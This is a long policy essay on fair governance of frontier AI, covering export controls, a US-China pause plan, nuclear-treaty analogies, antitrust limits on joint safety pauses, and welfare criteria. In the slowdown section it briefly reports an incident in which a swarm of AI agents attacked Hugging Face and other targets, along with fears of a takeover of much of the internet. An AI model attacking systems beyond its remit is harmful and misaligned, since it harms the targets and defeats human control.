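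Governments already limit who can develop advanced AI, to some extent, through chip export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of the machines that make them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, adversaries could buy almost none, and most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced a cap. The European Commission objected that only some European Union members were in the top tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, shortly before most of it was due to take effect.

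Controls of this kind may slow a reckless developer, and they don't physically harm anyone. But the countries they bind had no part in making them and have no neutral body to appeal to. Suspicion about the motives behind them is also hard to dispel. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. If a payment can lift a restriction, the restricted country will doubt that it was ever about safety.

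Smugglers also evade the controls, so the restrictions fall on careful buyers, who are the wrong people to restrain. Hashim and colleagues report that, a year later, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that a company called Megaspeed had allegedly diverted to China. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

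According to *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, the United States and China declare where their AI computing power is, and all new training stops while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that the two governments would jointly control new chips and audit each other's data centres. They would also be able to undo progress by destroying computing power if something went wrong. This is Critch's first idea, with two rival states jointly controlling the switch.

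Unlike most others in this debate, the plan would slow the leading developers without choosing one to win. It calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to move slowly towards superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants companies to be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders can check their work. People in countries that were not part of the negotiations could then at least see what the companies were doing.

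One risk of openness, raised by a reader who commented on the plan, is that somebody would find and publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to make sharing such research a crime. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could secretly run it without the other noticing. Secrecy would therefore be less fair to everyone else and might not preserve the deal.

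Scher and colleagues propose a stricter treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban some research, and track chips to verify compliance. They accept that this would give up the American lead and some useful AI. They also accept that it could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. A country that refused to join could still endanger everyone, so the coalition would need some way to induce or compel it to stop.

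Both plans start with the governments of the United States and China, which together rule about a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens cannot vote theirs out. *Executive summary* describes the two countries agreeing "and by extension the rest of the world". Starting with them may be the only practical way, since a treaty without either country would achieve little. The nuclear powers also agreed on terms among themselves first, and the countries that joined later still resent those terms.

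### The bargain over the bomb

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

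The Soviet Union objected mainly to the order of events. It would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans kept their bombs until some later stage. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would still know how to make more bombs. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could also be outvoted in the United Nations, where most members sided with Washington. Days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs first and work out controls afterwards. The Americans refused because they would have had to disarm with no way to check on Stalin. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

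Stalin might have rejected any terms, since his bomb programme was already under way. But the Soviet complaint was still reasonable, and it applies to any AI leader that tells others to stop now and promises to share control later. Under either proposal, one side had to trust the other first. Rivals that distrust each other can reduce that problem by moving in small, simultaneous steps, with inspections at each one.

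The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was a more successful bargain. It recognised the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

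Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many complain that the five nuclear-armed states it recognises have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament. There has been some progress, as the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Yet all five states still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect, and none has set a date for giving them up. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but the armed states did not change much in response. India never joined, and its leaders have called the treaty's division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has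 signed it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably made its members without nuclear weapons safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is worth having even though it is unfair in one respect. Members without nuclear weapons must forgo them now and accept inspections, while the nuclear-armed members' duty to pursue disarmament has no deadline.

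### Where AI is different

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares the agreements needed to contain AI with the control of nuclear weapons, and proposes hard caps on computing power. He thinks these caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Chips resemble enriched uranium in that respect. But a finished AI is a file that a thief can copy, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so an AI treaty would have to tighten its limits over time to remain as effective.

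Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate with AI than with nuclear power. Fuel for most nuclear power stations is not enriched enough for a bomb, whereas a model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons. Promising other countries "peaceful AI" would therefore lead to constant argument about what counts as peaceful. The country supplying the AI could also switch it off overnight, while a country with its own reactor can keep running it until the fuel is used up.

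Other differences from nuclear weapons make a fair bargain easier. A superintelligence might turn on its owner, which a bomb does not do, so the leading countries have a selfish reason to accept a ban. Nobody has superintelligence yet, whereas in 1968 five countries already had nuclear weapons and would not give them up. A treaty signed now could therefore forbid superintelligence to everyone on the same terms. Countries would still be unequal in chips, engineers and existing models, but the treaty would not have to make that inequality permanent. Once one country has a superintelligence that it can control, the others will be bargaining from roughly the Soviet position in 1946, perhaps with no prospect of catching up.

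### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments have had little part in these discussions. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, examined seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them, while only seven countries belonged to all of them. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa but also China, called for the United Nations to have the central role and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology.

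Poor countries would lose little from a worldwide ban on superintelligence, since they are unlikely to build it soon. They would lose much more from limits on ordinary AI, which they may badly need for medicine, farming and schools. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI. That access would be more secure if the treaty made it a right that members could enforce, since the countries that host the data centres could otherwise withdraw it in any dispute.

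The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests two further terms. The leading countries' duties should start on the same day as everyone else's, and inspectors should visit their data centres first, because that is where the danger is. An emergency might justify two governments starting a pause without asking other countries, but it would not justify ending the pause that way. Aguirre thinks the decision to build more powerful systems should belong to "humanity as a whole". If only the US and Chinese governments controlled the deal, they would decide when superintelligence is safe enough to build, and the four-fifths of humanity who live in other countries would bear the risk if they were wrong.

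## What does competition law say about acquiring or blocking rivals for safety?

Until Congress passes a licensing law or governments sign a treaty, competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) is the main legal limit on what AI companies may do to one another. It bears on fairness because powerful firms have argued in court for more than a century that they restrained their rivals for the public good. Some of those firms may well have been right about the dangers they cited, but courts have mostly refused to let them act on that belief without anyone else's approval.

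American antitrust law has three main prohibitions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Section 2 forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, and section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Under section 1, courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

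US antitrust law was meant to limit private power as well as keep prices low. Senator John Sherman told his colleagues in 1890 that a nation that would not accept a king in politics should not accept one over production and trade. His argument is close to Pettit's objection to living under a master.

### The engineers who would not bid

In the early 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its roughly 69,000 members from competing on price. Under its code of ethics, a client could discuss the fee only after choosing an engineer. The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society replied that engineers who had to underbid each other would skimp on their work, and that people would die in badly designed buildings. Models of AI races are based on the same idea, that competition leads rivals to skimp on safety.

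In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about building safety. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that judges applying the rule of reason may consider how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is a good thing. He said an exception for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous must get any exemption from Congress.

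The ruling was easier to accept because other laws already protected people from bad engineers. States license engineers and enforce building codes, and the victims of a collapse can sue. No statute yet requires AI developers to hold a license, and nobody would be left to sue if AI caused human extinction. A court that struck down a private safety agreement between AI companies might therefore leave no other safeguard in place. That risk is a better reason for Congress to act than for letting the companies decide.

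### The vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a safety code for electrical wiring that many American states and cities adopt as law with little change. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings, but not plastic conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it to the code. An expert panel agreed, but the association's members could still reject the proposal at their annual meeting.

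Opponents had a genuine safety argument, because burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. But Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies in the steel industry also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. They spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and travel, and organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

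Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, since governments would adopt the code. The Supreme Court had recognised in 1961, in a case about railroads campaigning against truckers, that American companies may lobby for laws that hurt their competitors. But in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Court held that this freedom did not cover the harm the code did in the market before any government adopted it. Allied Tube could have presented evidence to the association or lobbied governments directly, but it had no right to fill a private safety body with voters who shared its financial interest.

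The safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to run without government oversight could easily raise the same problem. If customers and insurers began to require its standards, a rival that failed to meet them would want to know who had voted and what the voters stood to gain. A standard based on published tests, with few votes for the companies that profit from it, would be much easier to defend.

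### Blocking a rival

If the leading developers agreed that nobody should sell computing power to a laboratory they considered reckless, their agreement would resemble a boycott that the US Supreme Court held illegal in 1941. In the 1930s, a guild of dress designers organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of its members' designs. It employed inspectors and held hearings to decide what counted as a copy. The Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if copying was unlawful, because the guild had set up a private court to punish it.

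A company that acts alone has much more freedom, even when it does a rival just as much damage. The timber company Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs in its part of the Pacific Northwest when a small sawmill, Ross-Simmons, went out of business. Ross-Simmons said that Weyerhaeuser had overpaid for logs to keep them from Ross-Simmons. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that such a claim fails unless the buyer paid so much that it sold its own products at a loss, and was likely to recover the loss once the rival had gone.

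By that standard, an AI leader could lawfully ruin a competitor by buying up scarce chips, as long as it used the chips profitably. The Court sensibly wanted to avoid punishing firms for bidding hard. But the test depends on costs and prices, so a rival could go out of business without any court considering whether its project was dangerous.

### Buying a rival to close it

Companies have to notify the US government of large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to challenge them. Companies cannot justify an anticompetitive merger by its wider benefits. In 1963 the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Philadelphia banks, which had argued that it would help the city's economy. The Court refused to attempt an "ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

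The purchases most like the plans at issue here are "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival's project to end it. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for them among more than 16,000 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. Acquired projects were about 23% less likely to be developed further when the buyer already had a drug for the same kind of illness that worked in the same way.

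Their estimate of how many deals were killer acquisitions assumes that buyers with overlapping products ended some projects on purpose and treated the rest normally. On that assumption, those buyers must have killed about 23% of the projects they bought to produce the shortfall. Since about 23% of all acquisitions involved an overlap, killer acquisitions made up 0.23 × 0.23, or roughly 5.3%, of the total. A different assumption raises the figure to 7.4%.

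The buyers' motive is inferred, but the pattern of deals supports the inference. Buyers were more likely to drop an overlapping project when they had few other competitors or when their own patents had years left. Such deals also clustered just below the size at which companies have to notify the government.

The drug company Questcor owned Acthar, a treatment for a rare form of infant epilepsy, and over the years raised its price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 it outbid other companies for the American rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, alleged that Questcor bought the drug to keep it off the market. Questcor's new owner settled in 2017 for $100 million and agreed to license Synacthen to another firm.

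### If the project really was dangerous

Ending a drug project is a loss if the drug would have helped patients, but not if it would have poisoned them. Suppose an AI project would be worth $10 billion to its customers and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the public gains if a buyer ends the project, even if the buyer only wanted to protect its profits. A buyer that sincerely cares about safety still harms the public if it ends a safe project because it misjudged the risk.

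Effects therefore matter more than motives, but outsiders have to estimate the effects from the buyer's evidence. The drug study suggests a way to check that evidence. A company that buys for safety should be equally willing to close dangerous projects whether or not they compete with its own. If it closes only competing projects, its safety argument deserves little weight.

Buying a rival may not reduce the danger if the buyer moves the rival's engineers and chips to a similar project of its own. Even if the buyer doesn't do this, the engineers could leave and start again, because California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor.

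The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a harmful drug, so a company buying a rival doesn't have to judge the safety of the rival's drug itself. An equally independent regulator for AI would make it far easier to justify buying a rival on safety grounds. If the regulator had already forbidden the rival's project, the purchase would remove little lawful competition.

Antitrust law also has a rough version of the necessity condition. A company may buy a failing competitor that would otherwise close, but only if it shows that no buyer who would harm competition less was willing to take it. The leading AI developer could similarly show that it needs to own a dangerous project by showing that no smaller, careful developer would take the project over and make it safe.

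### The call for a slowdown

The 2026 dispute began with what some customers took to be an agreement to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

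In an essay that followed on 12 September, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how they might go wrong, but that researchers could now put an extra year or two to good use.

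The plan had three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Sherman Act was an obstacle to the second step, so Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to permit them with a narrow antitrust waiver.

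Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Zuckerberg wanted no part of an "AI OPEC", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries.

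The comparison to a cartel is harsh, but it has some merit. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes a slowdown acceptable to companies for the same reason that cartels attract them. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with the others. If all of them cut this to $10 billion, none falls behind and each saves $10 billion. The world might be much safer, but the companies would be richer even if it weren't. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

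### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, a court order to stop the alleged conduct, and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

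The plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and their complaint cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

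The plaintiffs do not say the safety fears are fake. They do not object to each company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even thinks AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" control its safety. The suit is therefore partly about who should make decisions about AI safety, although the plaintiffs' claimed loss is that they got less value for their money.

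The companies have two fairly strong replies. First, praising a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, and the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove an agreement. Second, they were asking the government for permission, which the lobbying doctrine protects. Lehane's remark is harder to answer because it suggests that some cooperation had begun without permission, but working together on safety tests would be very different from agreeing to release weaker products. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that by early October no court had certified the case as a class action for other subscribers.

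Whatever its legal merits, treating a request for permission as evidence of guilt unfortunately rewards companies that cooperate quietly over companies that ask first and give outsiders a chance to object.

### Which safety agreements are risky?

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, analysed the problem before the suit in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He thinks companies could probably test each other's models, report accidents to each other and build models for safety research without breaking the law. Sharing release dates or prices would be riskier. So would agreeing that one company will serve businesses and another consumers, even if the aim was to avoid a race.

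A joint pause is the hardest case because it limits output. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves:

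| Form of pause | What each company commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing; it decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between companies | To have its models tested, report failures to the others and pause with them | High; a court might find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | To pause when an auditor reports that its own or another company's model has failed | Lower, but the effect resembles a joint limit on output |
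| Required by law | To obey the law | None |

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features needed to make a pause work, such as binding commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the engineers' case might prevent the companies from using safety as a justification. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation. If a slowdown made a $240 subscription worth 5% less to 50 million people, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion when tripled.

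Current law therefore favours pauses by a single company, which achieve the least. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This was lawful because Anthropic acted alone. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

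OpenAI could also break the law by keeping its 2018 promise to step aside for another project. Felstead thinks a company is legally free to stop competing whenever it likes, but a court might see a deal to assist that project as an agreement between competitors to limit output. The fairest private arrangement, in which a rival gives way voluntarily on negotiated terms, is therefore legally riskier than outbidding the rival for chips.

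### What Felstead would change

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) starts from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements to limit output. Felstead does not want a general exemption, but would let companies agree to a pause if they could show that it reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and if the process was transparent, temporary and open to review.

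Felstead would model the rules for sharing information on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. A draft bill by the Law Reform Institute would give the same protection to companies that share information about risks from frontier models, but would still let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

The antitrust agencies could help without waiting for Congress. Until December 2024 they had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests new ones that cover AI safety. The old guidelines treated joint research projects as safe from antitrust challenge if at least three independent rivals were doing similar work. That would rarely help with a pause, because a pause works only if nearly every frontier developer joins. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to sue over a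 particular plan, but a favourable answer does not bind the department later. Neither an answer nor new guidelines would stop customers from suing.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross a dangerous threshold, because developers who stop to obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Such a law would also settle who decides when to stop, a question that an exemption would leave to the companies.

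### A waiver, guidance or a law?

Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, considerably broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He does not oppose cooperation in general, and voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

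In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. An exemption is certainly open to abuse, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices. But companies can want protection from lawsuits and also sincerely fear a catastrophe. Their motives matter less than whether an exemption would let them do anything that safety doesn't require.

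The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts in November. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and argued that antitrust officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against safety. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber did not say how many experts answered, so the responses are useful as arguments but don't measure professional opinion. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver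 suggests.

Amodei's November essay put more emphasis on legislation. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Companies that obeyed such a law would not need a waiver. Lifland said the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough, and argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

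Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, because a few companies with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. Safety rules can help large companies hold back smaller rivals. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue will spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million will spend half. Competition law does little to prevent this, since companies may lobby for almost any rule they like.

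But a rule can benefit the leading company and still be necessary. Bruce Yandle, another economist, observed that Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' support doesn't prove that the Baptists were wrong. It is fairer to assess Amodei's plan by whom it would burden. Evaluators and speed limits would restrain Anthropic too, and Congress could exempt small companies whose models pose little danger. If the limits let every company improve at the same rate, though, Anthropic would keep its lead.

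### Safeguards the law already has

Competition law can supply much of the fair procedure that a private takeover lacks. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, Harold Silver. The exchange had a legal duty to police its members, but because it had given Silver no notice, reasons or chance to reply, the Court held that it could not claim protection from antitrust law. Later decisions narrowed the ruling, but it is still a good model for any organization that cuts off an AI developer.

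Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Felstead mentions, lets companies make agreements that serve national defence and gives them a legal defence against antitrust suits. Officials announce the meetings, chair them and keep a transcript. The Attorney General must find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used section 708 in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is doubtful that the section could authorise a pause in AI development, because Congress mainly wanted to increase supplies, not restrict them. But an AI law could copy its procedure and add a right for excluded rivals to appeal.

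These safeguards would still leave out most of the people who could be affected. Antitrust law protects competition, mainly to benefit customers. The four subscribers can sue because they may be getting less for their money. The girl in Azerbaijan buys nothing from any of the companies, so she could not sue if they slowed down too little and put her in danger, or if one bought all the others and gained power over her country. American courts also reject most claims for harm that buyers suffer in foreign markets.

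European law has sometimes counted an agreement's benefits to society as a whole. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement between nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society from lower pollution were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The Commission's current guidelines are stricter, and count such benefits only to the extent that the buyers share in them. Constantin notes that AI companies also can't get a waiver in advance, because Europe has no authority that grants them. They have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and risk a fine if they are wrong.

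The largest gap in competition law concerns a developer that becomes dominant on its own. American law does not forbid a company to hold a monopoly it gained with a better product. A laboratory that refused to pause and reached a decisive strategic advantage alone might therefore break no antitrust law, even though two laboratories that agreed to pause for a month might have to pay billions.

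## How do such plans score on impartial welfare criteria?

An impartial welfare criterion ranks outcomes or policies by people's welfare, counting no one for more because of who they are. It covers everyone, whereas antitrust courts mainly consider how an agreement affects buyers. A girl in Azerbaijan matters as much as Anthropic's largest shareholder. People who say that a power-concentrating action would be best for humanity usually have a criterion of this kind in mind, but there are several, and they can rank the same plan differently.

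### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and show only how the criteria work. Suppose AI development can end in three ways. A catastrophe leaves everyone with a welfare of 0, and a future with shared power gives everyone 100. The third possibility is rule by a few, whose average value, v, is in dispute. The world can let developers race or let one of them concentrate power:

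| | Catastrophe | Shared power | Rule by a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Concentrating | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Expected welfare is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If v is the value of rule by a few, racing has an expected welfare of 75 + 0.05v and concentrating power has 60 + 0.3v. Concentrating power halves the risk of catastrophe but makes rule by a few six times as likely, so it scores higher only if v is more than 60.

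More generally, concentrating power scores higher than racing if v is more than 100 × (1 − c/r), where c is the number of percentage points by which it cuts the chance of catastrophe and r is the number by which it raises the chance of rule by a few. Here c is 10 and r is 25, so v must exceed 60. That threshold would fall to 20 if racing carried a 30% risk of catastrophe and a 65% chance of shared power, and rise to 80 if those figures were 15% and 80%. If they were 40% and 55%, concentrating power would score higher even if life under the few were worth nothing.

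An average can hide a great deal, so let 10% of people be insiders, who get 100 under rule by a few, and 90% outsiders, who get 40. Then v is 46, and people's prospects are:

| | Racing | Concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 80 | 90 |
| Outsiders | 77 | 72 |
| Average | 77.3 | 73.8 |

Now suppose the few promise outsiders 80, but outsiders still get 40 if the few break the promise. Outsiders gain from concentrating only if the few would keep it more than half the time. (This assumes that rulers who emerged from a race would make the same promise and keep it as often. If only the concentrating plan includes the promise, 42% is enough.)

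Average welfare rises if the few keep the promise more than 39% of the time, which is a lower threshold than outsiders need to benefit. At 45%, concentrating power raises the average from 78.1 to 78.7 but lowers outsiders' prospects from 77.9 to 77.4. A leader could then truthfully say that its plan raised humanity's expected welfare, even though nine in ten people would have better prospects without it.

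### Why add welfare up?

Total welfare is W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N, where each w is one person's welfare and N is the number of people. Average welfare is W/N. As long as the population is fixed, the two always give the same ranking, and racing scores highest on both in the basic example.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's welfare in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it without much mathematics. Harsanyi assumes that the value of a gamble, both for each person and morally, is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. He also assumes ex ante Pareto, which implies that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for every person.

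Suppose one coin toss will free both Ann and Bob on heads and neither on tails, while another will free Ann on heads and Bob on tails. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of freedom under either toss, so the tosses are equally good. If freeing neither is worth 0, then half the value of freeing both equals half the value of freeing Ann alone plus half the value of freeing Bob alone. Freeing both is therefore worth as much as freeing Ann alone plus freeing Bob alone. Impartiality also requires that Ann's and Bob's welfare count equally.

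Amartya Sen, another economist, objected that Harsanyi's numbers describe how people should rank gambles and need not be amounts of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, but think the theorem still matters because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If keeping your present welfare is as good for you as an even chance of doubling it or losing it all, we should simply add up people's welfare. If keeping what you have is better for you, we should give extra weight to people who are badly off.

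In his other well-known argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. In the example, that observer has a 10% chance of being an insider and so expects 77.3 from racing and 73.8 from concentrating power. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that a very cautious observer could care almost only about the worst position. Such an observer might well choose to concentrate power, because that halves the chance of ending up at 0.

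### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. They transform each person's welfare before adding it up, so that W = g(w₁) + … + g(w_N), where g rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. The square root is a simple choice of g. It turns 40 into 6.3 and 100 into 10, so the first 40 points of welfare count for more than the next 60.

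One might expect this to condemn a plan that hurts outsiders. But under uncertainty there are several ways to apply the idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out three:

- **Ex post.** Transform everyone's welfare in each outcome, then take the expected value. Per person, racing scores 7.83 and concentrating 8.01, so concentrating wins.
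- **Ex ante.** Work out each person's expected welfare, then transform it and add. Racing wins by 8.79 to 8.59.
- **Equally distributed equivalent.** For each outcome, find the equal level of welfare that would be just as good, then take the expected value. Rule by a few is equivalent to 44.8 for everyone, and racing wins by 77.2 to 73.4.

The ex post rule favours concentrating power because the worst-off people in the example are those who die in a catastrophe. Outsiders, at a welfare level of 40, are much better off than the dead, though much worse off than insiders.

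Choosing among the rules is hard because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no prioritarian rule can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and the principle that one prospect is better than another if it turns out better whatever happens. The ex ante rule violates the second principle, and the other two violate the first.
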